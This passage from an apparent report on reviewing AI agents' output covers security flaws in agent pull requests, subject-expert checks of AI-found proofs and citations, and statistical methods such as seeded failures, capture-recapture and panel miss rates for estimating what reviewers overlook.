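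Differences among developers offer indirect evidence about training. In the 2021 experiment, developers who had taken security courses or kept up with security news were more likely to find the injection, but these differences were no longer significant once Braz and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. Developers who said they considered vulnerabilities while coding, or who said they reviewed code often, still did better. Those who said they considered vulnerabilities while coding were also more likely to find the log leak in 2022. Regular practice may therefore matter more than having taken a course, although developers reported their own habits and training, and someone who cares about security is likely to do both.

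The size of the specialist's advantage matters because few people are qualified to search code for vulnerabilities by hand (Votipka, 2020, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*). If instructed developers can be relied on to catch weak password protection, an expert's time is better spent on other defects. Access control and input validation defects are likely candidates because reviewers missed them so often in Chromium OS, though the counts don't show that a specialist would have caught them.

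### Security flaws in agents' pull requests

Agents now submit changes meant to make software more secure, and people have to decide whether to accept them. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 of these among about 33,600 pull requests by five coding agents, all in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Projects had merged 52.4% of them, closed 32.4% without merging, and left the rest open. The pull requests date from before August 2025.

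In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same collection but checked the candidates by hand, and found 1,293 security-related pull requests. Projects had merged 61.5% of those that were no longer open. The same calculation gives 61.8% for Rabbi and colleagues' smaller set, which was selected differently. Projects merged more of the agents' other pull requests (77.3%) and more of the security changes written by humans (79.2%).

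Much of the gap between agents' security changes and their other work comes from size rather than extra caution about security. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the pull requests by description length, a rough measure of the size of a change. Among those with short and medium descriptions, projects merged security changes about as often as any others. A gap remained only among those with the longest descriptions, where projects merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of the rest. The comparison with human-written changes doesn't adjust for length.

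Reviewers seem to spend more time on agents' security work. Among the pull requests with the longest descriptions, the typical security change took 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for other changes. Some of that time may have been spent waiting. Neither study checked by hand whether reviewers had found the flaws in the code they merged.

Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for patterns associated with security weaknesses, on each project before and after the agent's change. In 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), the change triggered at least one new alert. The most common alerts concerned text-matching rules that an attacker could use to slow a program down and commands built from unchecked input.

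Their results by agent show new scanner alerts in 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14.4%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13.2%). If the alerts marked real flaws and reviewers rejected changes because of them, the rate should be clearly higher among the rejected requests. But most rejections had no visible connection with security. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of them, and another 12.3% of the rejected requests had gone inactive.

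A scanner alert flags code that may turn out to be harmless, so alerts in 14.4% of merged changes don't mean that reviewers let a security flaw through in all of them. Rabbi and colleagues also used only one scanner with its standard rules, which can miss weaknesses. The true share of flawed changes could be lower or higher than 15.4%. Without a similar scan of human-written security changes, the figure also can't show whether agents introduce more flaws than people do.

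The number of findings can depend more on the scanner than on the code. In Andročec (2026), *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tools that examine code without running it reported about seven findings per web application built with Python or Node.js, but only 0.6 per PHP application. This difference does not necessarily mean the PHP applications were safer, because the PHP-specific scanner found almost nothing and no tool checked the outside packages those applications relied on.

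Andročec's main experiment avoids part of this problem by comparing applications that went through the same scanners. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built 100 small web applications twice. One request described only what the application should do, and the other added a paragraph of security requirements, including that users can act only on their own records. The added paragraph reduced findings per application by about a third, with a similar effect for both agents.

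People who write code respond to such requests too. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students wrote code to store passwords. Half were asked for a secure solution, and 12 of those 20 achieved some level of protection. None of the other 20, whose task didn't mention security, stored the passwords securely.

The clinic's developer could therefore ask for security twice, when giving the agent the job and when sending the result for review. The first request may change what there is to review. In Andročec's experiment, the security paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared, and these came with more serious warnings about known flaws. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own code would see that it had improved but miss the new risk from the packages.

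## Errors that only a subject expert recognises

The clinic's wrong dose is a pharmacy mistake, and it would be as wrong in a letter as it is in the code. Agents can make this kind of error in any work that depends on subject knowledge. They might apply the wrong clinical threshold in a report, misread a statute in a memo, or prove something weaker than the question asked for. Such work can still be well written, consistent and properly laid out, and reviewers who judge it by those qualities will approve it.

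Mathematics shows most clearly what the expert contributes, because computers can now do a large part of the checking.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a formal language for mathematics, with software that checks proofs written in it. A person or, often these days, an AI system writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from what came before. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the definitions as written in Lean, so reviewers don't need to look for gaps in the argument.

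Formal checking works even for proofs that nobody could referee by hand. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the release as a Lean formalisation of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Mathematicians still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on, but not the rest. Lean's kernel has only the formal text, so it cannot check whether that text matches what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis, whether somebody published the result decades ago, or whether the result is worth having.

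### A proof that both Lean and experts checked

In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, found with a research system that ran on a non-public Anthropic model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, explains it in a blog post, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The conjecture concerns polynomials that take *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and return a number between 0 and 1. The degree *d* measures how complicated the polynomial is, and a bit's influence measures how much flipping that bit tends to change the result. According to the conjecture, if the result varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of *d*. The proof gives a lower bound of roughly 1/*d*⁶.

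When a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can repeatedly work out which unread bit matters most and look it up, until the answer hardly depends on the rest. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

Suppose that whoever wrote the conjecture in Lean had let the bound depend on *n* as well as *d*. The theorem would then be easy to prove, because the influences of the *n* bits add up to at least the polynomial's variance, so one of them must be at least the variance divided by *n*. Lean would accept that proof too, but the conjecture would still be open, because the hard part is showing that the bound does not shrink as inputs get longer. A reviewer has to know what the conjecture is for to notice the substitution.

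Physical Superintelligence dealt with this risk in several ways. It formalised both its version of the original conjecture and its main theorem, and Lean's kernel checked them, as Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version and Jim Halverson checked the proof. Halverson helped lead the project, so outside readers are a better check. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who had earlier proved a special case, wrote an exposition of the proof for other mathematicians. Aaronson, who remarked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it. He trusted it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had understood it.

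Experts also had to correct mistakes about what the theorem implies. One computer scientist told his followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The proof has no bearing on the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers by exploiting a repeating pattern, because the theorem is about random data. Swayne adds that the theorem limits how often a computer must read its input, not how long the whole computation takes. If an agent had made that claim about quantum supremacy in its report, the report would have been wrong even though the proof was correct.

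Some machine-checked proofs don't get such readers straight away. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people can follow.

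### Proofs of a different statement

In September 2026 OpenAI proved, with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Whether this settles the Millennium Prize problem about those equations depends on which version of the problem counts. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) matches the proof to two of the official statements of the problem, both of which allow a force, while Liu treats the version without a force as the Millennium problem. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for that version in November. Liu also reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one, and running Lean again would not resolve either disagreement.

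Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous as written, as with problem 728 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, the AI solution answers a strengthened version that its authors took to be what Erdős meant. That is reasonable, but only someone who knows the area can judge whether they chose the right version.

### What experts found in the Erdős answers

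Google DeepMind measured how often this happens. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia checks its own answers, and 212 passed. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and had mathematicians grade the other 200.

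| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the question intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct in the intended sense | 13 | 6.5% |

A reviewer who checked only whether each argument was valid would have approved 63 answers, but almost four in five of those answered a different question from the one Erdős intended.

Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. The database states its conventions, but the team had not given them to Aletheia, which often picked another legitimate definition. So some of these failures came from missing context, and a reviewer who had not seen the conventions could easily have made the same mistake.

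Non-specialists could also spot misreadings. Most of the first graders were mathematicians from outside the relevant field, and they passed only 27 answers on to specialists. Since 63 answers were technically correct, the first graders must have set aside at least 36 of these. Many of the misread problems had trivial solutions, and any mathematician would be suspicious of a trivial solution to a famous mathematician's open problem. The first graders worked quickly and accepted that their judgements would be noisier, so they may also have discarded some good answers.

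Other misreadings went undetected for longer. Problem 75 concerns infinite networks of points joined by lines, coloured so that joined points have different colours. The question is whether such a network can need uncountably many colours even though every finite part of it contains a large group of points with no lines between them. The problem is not trivial, and Aletheia answered it correctly by applying a theorem published in 2020. The team learned that the listed problem was not the intended one only when it consulted outside experts. The database entry was an accurate copy from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem, although he had stated it correctly elsewhere.

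Another DeepMind model answered a stronger version of the problem. The corrected wording of that version limits the network to at most the smallest uncountable infinity of points, and the model's network had more. A proof of the uncorrected version would have passed Lean's check.

Checking whether an answer was new took even more work. The team classed five of the 13 meaningful answers as apparently new, three as rediscoveries of published results, and five as existing solutions that Aletheia had found. The number of new answers was once nine but fell as people searched the literature. The answer to problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. Liu, citing a companion paper, gives four autonomous solutions instead of five.

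Agents have improved so much since December 2025 that the 68.5% is no guide to how often they are wrong today. One of the study's reservations about Lean is also becoming less relevant. Feng and colleagues pointed out that very little of the mathematical literature existed in Lean, which limited what an AI could build on. By September 2026 Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and Fortnow remarks that this attracted little attention. But as checking the steps becomes easier, experts will spend more of their time establishing what a question meant and who has already answered it.

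Sending an answer to the person who posed the question can save some of that time, because that person knows what they meant. The *Bolzano* team (2026) ran 3,800 automated attempts at open problems and sent a few hundred solutions to the researchers whose papers the problems came from. Some of those researchers plan to add the results to their papers. This kind of check isn't possible for problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996.

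### Scientists who know the content but miss the citations

Subject experts can miss an error that anyone with a search engine could find. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues asked ten scientists and engineers, each with between 10 and 45 years of research experience, to judge an AI system's answers about their own research papers. Each participant asked twelve questions about three of their papers, commented freely on the answers, and then checked the answers again against a list of possible errors.

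| Error in the answers | Scientists who noticed it unprompted | Scientists who noticed it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper's content | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important details | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Only one scientist noticed a faulty citation unprompted, because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. The published table shows that eight found such errors with the list, but the text names only five. Even if only five did, at least six of the ten scientists had false citation details in front of them on the first reading, and five of those six missed them.

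These scientists knew enough to check a citation, but they were reading for content, much as the uninstructed developers in the security experiments were reading for structure. Some might have found more errors on a second reading even without the list, as in the experiment that gave developers a second look. Still, the list helped a lot with citation errors and only a little with errors of content, which most had already noticed. Confirming that a paper exists and has the stated authors takes no scientific training, so a team need not spend an expert's time on it, but judging whether the paper supports the claim does require training.

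Where the scientists did well, their knowledge clearly mattered. When one expert asked what a diffractive optic is, the system said it changes light by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. Someone outside the field would probably accept that, but the expert pointed out that these optics work by diffraction alone. When the same expert asked how they are made, the system described their properties and uses. Nearly everything in that answer was true, but it did not answer the question. Most of the technically correct Erdős answers failed in the same way.

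The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that is now far out of date. A current agent would probably invent fewer citations, but experts wouldn't necessarily be more likely to notice the ones it did invent.

An earlier stage of the research compared two experts with a non-specialist, the developer of the AI system. The experts, both scientists, wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the system's answers. They and the developer then labelled the errors, which produced 49 different labels. Both sides used 20 of these, only the experts used 15, and only the developer used 14. The developer paid more attention to whether the system had extracted information properly, and the experts to scholarly quality and whether a reader would be misled. In one answer about testing a microphone array, the developer and the expert both noticed that something was missing, but only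 the expert recognised that the answer had confused the sequence of tests.

These are not detection rates, because different labels can describe the same error, some labels were praise, and the developer worked from the experts' written comments, so did not have to find the errors alone. Still, the comparison suggests that a specialist's review may leave out things a non-specialist would have raised.

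### Clinical thresholds and statutes

A misreading of a genuine source is harder to notice than a false citation, which is easy to expose by looking it up. Suppose the clinic asks its agent for a written policy on repeat prescriptions. The agent writes that patients need a blood test if their kidney function is below 30 on the usual scale, and it links to the right guideline. The guideline does give 30, but a later table raises the threshold to 45 for patients who take a second medicine, which many of the clinic's patients use. A layperson who follows the link finds the number and is satisfied. A general practitioner may suspect an exception and keep reading, while a kidney specialist would probably already know about it.

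The policy also states that privacy law lets the clinic keep each request for two years, and the words "two years" do appear in the statute. But another section counts the two years from the patient's last treatment, so the agent has the wrong deletion date for most patients. Anyone can confirm the quotation, but it takes some legal training to know that a time limit can't be applied without finding the clause that defines when it begins.

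In both cases the specialist knows where else to look. Experiments could measure how often that matters in practice by giving the same AI drafts to specialists, generalists and lay readers, with the same instructions, and recording which errors only one group reports. The 15 labels from the microphone research and the 14 from the materials research cannot replace such a comparison, because they come from two fields of engineering and one developer.

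### How often experts agree

Experts in the same occupation often disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, with contributors including nurses, lawyers and engineers. For 220 of the tasks, experienced people from the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

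When two experts compared the same two pieces of work, their agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. Their verdicts counted as full agreement when they matched, half when only one expert called a tie, and none when the experts preferred different pieces.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often a single expert is wrong. Suppose one piece of work is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently identifies the better one with probability *q*. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 0.708 implies a *q* of about 0.82, so a single expert would be wrong nearly one time in five. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often than this model predicts, and the true error rate could be higher.

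Patwardhan and colleagues also took cases in which one expert had judged GPT-5's work worse than the human's and asked other experts in the occupation how serious the failure was. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better. Experts called the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings (catastrophic in roughly 3%) and usable but weaker in most of the rest. A team that relied on the first verdict alone would have recorded many failures that a second expert would not have counted as failures.

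The graders were choosing the better of two pieces of work, and style and layout could sway them as well as accuracy, so this result does not mean that experts miss three serious errors in ten. Two pharmacists might disagree about which of two patient leaflets is better, yet both object immediately to a dose five times too low. Differing standards may also explain why the maintainers in METR's study rejected some changes that their projects had already merged.

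Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As agents improve, experts may therefore disagree more often about which work is better. Mathematicians can also disagree about proofs written in ordinary language. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own research as a test for AI systems. Liu reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, so some assessors may have disagreed.

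An expert's reasons are often more useful than the verdict. If a lawyer rejects the clinic's policy and cites the section that says when the two-year period begins, a second lawyer can read that section and confirm the error in minutes. If the first lawyer says only that the policy seems weak, the clinic has just one opinion, and another lawyer might well disagree.

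## Measuring detection rates and calculating what a group of reviewers misses

A detection table has a row for each failure class, a column for each reviewer or type of reviewer, and a detection rate in each cell. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives the data for a small one. The data come from an experiment that predates AI agents, in which 27 computer science students read the code of two simulated railway signalling programs and 36 others tested the same programs. The programs contained 16 planted faults, four of them in code that dealt with train routes.

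| Type of fault | Found by reading the code | Found by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Train routes (4 faults) | 30% | 71% |
| Other (12 faults) | 67% | 45% |

On average the readers found 57% of the faults and the testers 52%, which hides how differently they did on each type.

To fill in a cell, you need to know how many failures the outputs contained, including those nobody reported. A team can plant the failures itself, trace failures that were discovered later, or estimate the number from how much reviewers' findings overlap.

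### Planting failures

When the team plants errors, or seeded failures, it knows how many there are to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on research manuscripts by planting 145 errors in defined categories. Some errors made a number in the abstract disagree with the results, and others made a stated conclusion the opposite of what the rest of the paper supported. The clinic could do the same by changing the volume in a dose conversion or deleting the check on who owns a record. If it keeps the correct version, the difference between the two files is the answer key. Kwon (2026) set up a test of AI code reviewers this way in *We Fixed the Scorer First*.

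The main risk is that planted failures are easier to find than real ones. Musa and colleagues raised this objection in 1984 to Mills's 1972 method for estimating how many real defects remain, as cited in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Suppose a team plants 20 failures, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The reviewer caught 75% of the planted failures. If they also caught 75% of the real ones, there are 40 real failures in total and 10 are undiscovered. But if they caught only half of the real ones, there are 60 in total and 30 are undiscovered.

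Planting copies of real mistakes reduces this problem. The railway faults, for example, came from fieldwork at signalling companies. But nobody can copy a mistake that no one has noticed, so even realistic planted mistakes leave out some of the hardest failures. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know they are being tested. A team can avoid that by planting failures in ordinary work, as long as reviewers have agreed to occasional tests and someone removes the failures before release.

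Someone also has to decide whether a reviewer's comment identifies the planted failure. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and used a program to match AI reviewers' reports to the errors. The program could count a report as correct if it pointed to the right line but described a different problem. It also counted a report of a real, unplanted defect as a false alarm. Automatic scoring can therefore make reviewers look better or worse than they are, so a person should check a sample of the matches.

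### Tracing escaped failures

Tracing starts from failures found after review. Paul and colleagues did this for human-written code in Chromium OS. For every line that a security fix altered or deleted, they used the project's version history to find the change that had last modified it. When a fix only added lines, such as a missing check, they looked up the last change to the lines on either side. They checked the results by hand. They could use only 40% of the 591 fixed bugs they started with, because the other fixes had not gone through the project's own review system.

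Tracing has the advantage of using real failures from real reviews, but some kinds of failure are much more likely than others to come to light. At the clinic, the pharmacy would probably call about a duplicate order within days, while the ten-year retention period might never come up. After a year of tracing, the clinic could conclude that its reviewers were excellent at catching privacy failures because it had no record of one they missed. Recent reviews also look better than old ones, because the failures they missed have had less time to surface.

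Pooling several reviewers' findings and treating the combined list as complete has a similar weakness. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared people and AI models at choosing studies for a literature review. It counted 316 eligible studies, but a study could count as eligible only if at least one of four screening workflows had put it forward, so the total leaves out any that all four overlooked. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), Elder, Zahan and colleagues used four techniques to search a large human-written medical records system. Each technique found vulnerabilities that the others missed, and there may be more that all four missed.

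Song's experiment shows how large the distortion can be, because it used a known number of planted errors, 150. One AI reviewer found 56 and another found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85. If those 85 were taken as the full list, the reviewers' detection rates would be 66% and 75%. Their actual rates were 37% and 43%.

### Estimating unseen failures from the overlap

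Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch another batch. If half of the new batch have marks, the marked animals are probably about half of the population. In a review, the failures one reviewer finds are the marked animals, and the failures another reviewer finds are the new batch.

Suppose Ana and Ben review a plan separately. Ana finds 12 failures, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's failures. If he finds half of all failures, his 10 imply a total of 20. Between them they found 16, so about four remain. In general, the estimated total is

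*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found. The team therefore has to record how many failures only Ana found, how many only Ben found and how many they shared, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out. It is not enough to keep a merged list.

The formula assumes that Ben is as likely to find a failure Ana missed as one she caught. He is usually less likely to, because some failures are obvious and others are hard for everybody to find. The obvious ones end up on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For Song's two AI reviewers, the formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. That implies they missed 17 errors, when they actually missed 65.

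Reviewers with different specialties can make the estimate too high. If a security engineer and a pharmacist each find five failures and only one is on both lists, the formula gives a total of 25, even if the output contains just 12. If they share none, the formula gives no estimate. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because one reviewer's mistaken report seldom appears on the other's list.

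Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA software professionals' reviews of human-written requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With three, the best version was typically 27% too low. Briand and colleagues recommend that version, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but only with four or more reviewers. They also cite a simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta in which sorting defects into classes of similar difficulty improved the estimates. Most agent outputs get one or two reviewers, which is too few for a reliable estimate, but a small overlap between two reviewers' findings is still a useful warning that failures remain.

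### What a group misses

Once the table is filled in, a team can estimate what a group of reviewers will miss. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the probability that reviewer *j* catches a failure of class *i*. If the reviewers' misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss tells you nothing about whether another will miss it too, the chance that all *k* reviewers miss the failure is

(1 − *d*ᵢ₁) × (1 − *d*ᵢ₂) × … × (1 − *d*ᵢₖ)

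For example, if one reviewer catches 60% of failures in a class and another catches 40%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%.

When every reviewer has the same chance λ of finding any failure, *k* reviewers miss a share (1 − λ)ᵏ. Out of *N* failures, they should find *N*(1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ). Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this curve to 11 studies of human-designed user interfaces in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. Their average λ was 0.31, so five evaluators would find about 84% of the problems.

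That average covers a wide range. Three groups separately evaluated the same telephone banking system. The fitted λ was 0.21 for people without special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for usability specialists who also knew telephone interfaces. According to the curve, three evaluators from the first group would find 51% of the problems, three from the second would find 76%, and three from the third would find 93%.

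The clinic's four failures need the version with separate rates for each class. The rates below are invented.

| Failure | Generalist | Security engineer | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Record access | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Dose | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Retention | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The clinic could use one generalist, three equally able generalists, or three reviewers, one of each type. Multiplying the reviewers' chances of a miss along each row gives the probability that none of them catches that failure.

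| Failure | One generalist | Three generalists | Mixed trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Record access | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Dose | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Retention | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| **Expected misses out of four** | **3.15** | **2.39** | **1.45** |

Adding two more generalists to the first prevents less than one miss on average, and nearly half of that improvement comes from the duplicate order, which one generalist already had a fair chance of catching. The mixed trio does much better overall but is four times as likely as the three generalists to miss the duplicate order, because the pharmacist can't help catch it.

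The three reviewers still miss the error in the retention period 77% of the time. All three read the change, but none knows privacy law. Adding a second pharmacist would lower that figure only to 69%. Adding a privacy lawyer who catches 80% of such failures (another invented rate) would lower it to 15%.

Using one average rate for the generalists would hide much of this. Their average across the four failures is about 0.21. With that rate, Nielsen and Landauer's curve predicts that three generalists will miss 1.95 failures instead of 2.39. The curve overestimates what the extra reviewers will find because it treats the wrong dose and the duplicate order as equally likely to be found.

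The totals also treat all four failures as equally serious. Similarly, Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method that finds many small software faults may do little for reliability. The clinic could multiply each probability by the harm the failure would cause before adding them up, which would probably strengthen the case for the pharmacist.

### When reviewers miss the same failures

Reviewers' misses are seldom independent. Suppose a large project contains 100 record-access failures and two security engineers review it separately, each catching 70% on average. The first engineer misses 30. If the misses were independent, the second would miss 30% of those, leaving nine failures that neither catches.

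Now suppose that 60 of the failures are easy and 40 are hard. Each engineer catches 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, which is still 70 out of 100. The first engineer misses six easy failures and 24 hard ones. The second misses 10% of those six and 60% of those 24, so 15 remain. The second review catches 15 failures instead of the expected 21, even though the engineers never spoke to each other.

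This is an example of correlated misses, the tendency of reviewers to overlook the same failures. If one engineer missed a failure, it is probably hard to catch, so the other is more likely to miss it too. Littlewood and colleagues proved that this happens whenever some failures are harder than others for a given method. Applying the method twice then misses a larger share of failures than it would if the misses were independent, and the excess equals the variance of the miss probability across failures. For the engineers, the variance is 0.06, which accounts for the difference between 9% and 15%.

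A detection table can therefore understate what a group of reviewers misses even if every rate in it is correct, because each rate averages easier and harder failures. In the railway experiment, the average rates for the two types of fault imply that two code readers would miss 20.7% of the faults. Using a separate rate for each of the 16 faults raises the figure to 24.4%. Splitting a broad class of failures can reduce this error. For example, the clinic might separate record-access failures that are visible in the changed lines from those that depend on another file.

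Reviewers can also share a blind spot because of how the team set up the review. If nobody gets the database definition, or nobody is asked to consider privacy, adding another equally skilled reviewer may not help much. AI reviewers can also miss the same things. In Song's experiment, both reviewers missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent.

Two reviewers using different methods can miss fewer failures than independence predicts when the failures that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In one of the railway programs, code readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%, so independence predicts that a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. Calculating the chance that both miss each fault separately gives 17.9%, compared with 25.3% for two readers. In the other program, the reader and tester did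 slightly worse than independence predicts (19.9% against 19.4%), but still better than two readers (23.5%). Littlewood and colleagues calculated these figures from students working alone, with only eight faults per program, so the figures are better evidence for how the mathematics works than for how much a real pair would gain.

### False alarms and the threshold for reporting

A reviewer who catches more failures may simply be more willing to report a suspicion. Suppose two pharmacists check the same 100 doses, 10 of which are wrong. One reports a dose only when sure, and catches six of the wrong doses while questioning two correct ones. The other reports any doubtful dose, and catches nine while questioning 30 correct ones.

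A detection table would show rates of 60% and 90%, but the pharmacists may be equally skilled. To find out, the clinic could ask both to mark each dose as certainly wrong, possibly wrong or fine. If the cautious pharmacist's "certain" and "possible" marks together also cover nine wrong doses and 30 correct ones, the pharmacists differ only in how readily they report an error. If those marks cover 30 correct doses but only six wrong ones, the other pharmacist is better at telling wrong doses from correct ones. A test therefore has to include correct outputs, and the table needs a false alarm rate next to each detection rate.

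Precision, the share of reports that are real failures, also doesn't show how many failures a reviewer misses. The cautious pharmacist's precision is 75% and the other's is 23%, but the cautious one let four wrong doses through and the other let through one. Kwon warns that an AI review system can raise its precision by discarding doubtful findings, and that a report of only the remaining findings won't show how many discarded ones were real. Kwon's system keeps a list of the findings it dropped and audits that list before it marks a review complete.

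The formula for group misses assumes that the team will act on one reviewer's report. To avoid false alarms, a team might instead act only when at least two reviewers report the same failure. For the clinic's mixed trio, this rule would cut the chance of catching the wrong dose from 82% to 8%, because the generalist and the security engineer would rarely report it too. It would be better to ask the pharmacist to explain the report and then check the explanation.

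### How many planted failures a table needs

Small tests give very rough rates. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted failures, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 86%. An interval calculated this way includes the reviewer's true rate in about 95% of such tests. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 100 failures per cell to estimate a rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 25 to estimate it to within 20.

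Twenty cases can still reveal a large difference. If a generalist catches one wrong dose out of 20 and a pharmacist catches 16, the confidence intervals for their detection rates are far apart. Even when a reviewer misses none of *n* cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so a reviewer who catches 12 out of 12 might miss as many as a quarter of such failures.

These numbers apply to separate failures, not repeated readings of the same ones. Kwon gave AI reviewers eight files with planted defects and ran each setup three times on each file. One setup found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. If the 24 runs were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. But the reviewers usually found a given defect in all three runs or in none, so the repeats added little information. When Kwon treated each file as a single case,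 the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% cutoff. Kwon concludes that the comparison needs 12 to 25 different cases and that more repeats would not help.

Tests with many people can have the same weakness. The security experiments by Braz and colleagues each used only two flaws, so they give fairly precise detection rates for those flaws but are much weaker evidence about other flaws of the same type.

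If the clinic planted 100 failures in each of four classes and had three types of reviewer read each one, it would need 1,200 readings. Few clinics could afford that, but many of the detection rates don't need to be precise. The clinic doesn't need to test whether the pharmacist can spot a missing permission check. Planting 25 record-access failures and counting how many the generalist catches when asked to look for them would be more useful, because the result could change whether the clinic pays for a security engineer.

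## Panels of reviewers with different expertise

The clinic's mixed trio beat three generalists, but only in a calculation with invented detection rates. A fair test with real reviewers must compare groups of the same size, because a third reader of any kind usually finds something the first two missed. Few experiments meet that condition, and nearly all of them use documents, interfaces or medical cases made by people rather than agents.

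### Giving similar people different roles

A team can make a panel more varied without hiring anyone by using perspective-based reading, in which each inspector reads from a different point of view. For example, with a requirements specification, which describes what a program should do, one inspector acts as a tester and writes a test for each requirement, another acts as a designer and sketches a design, and a third acts as a user and drafts a manual. The inspector writing tests needs to know the correct result and its units, so they will get stuck if a requirement leaves these out.

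Perspective-based reading is one kind of scenario-based reading, in which each inspector follows a written procedure with a particular emphasis. Another kind is defect-based reading, in which the procedures focus on classes of defect, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

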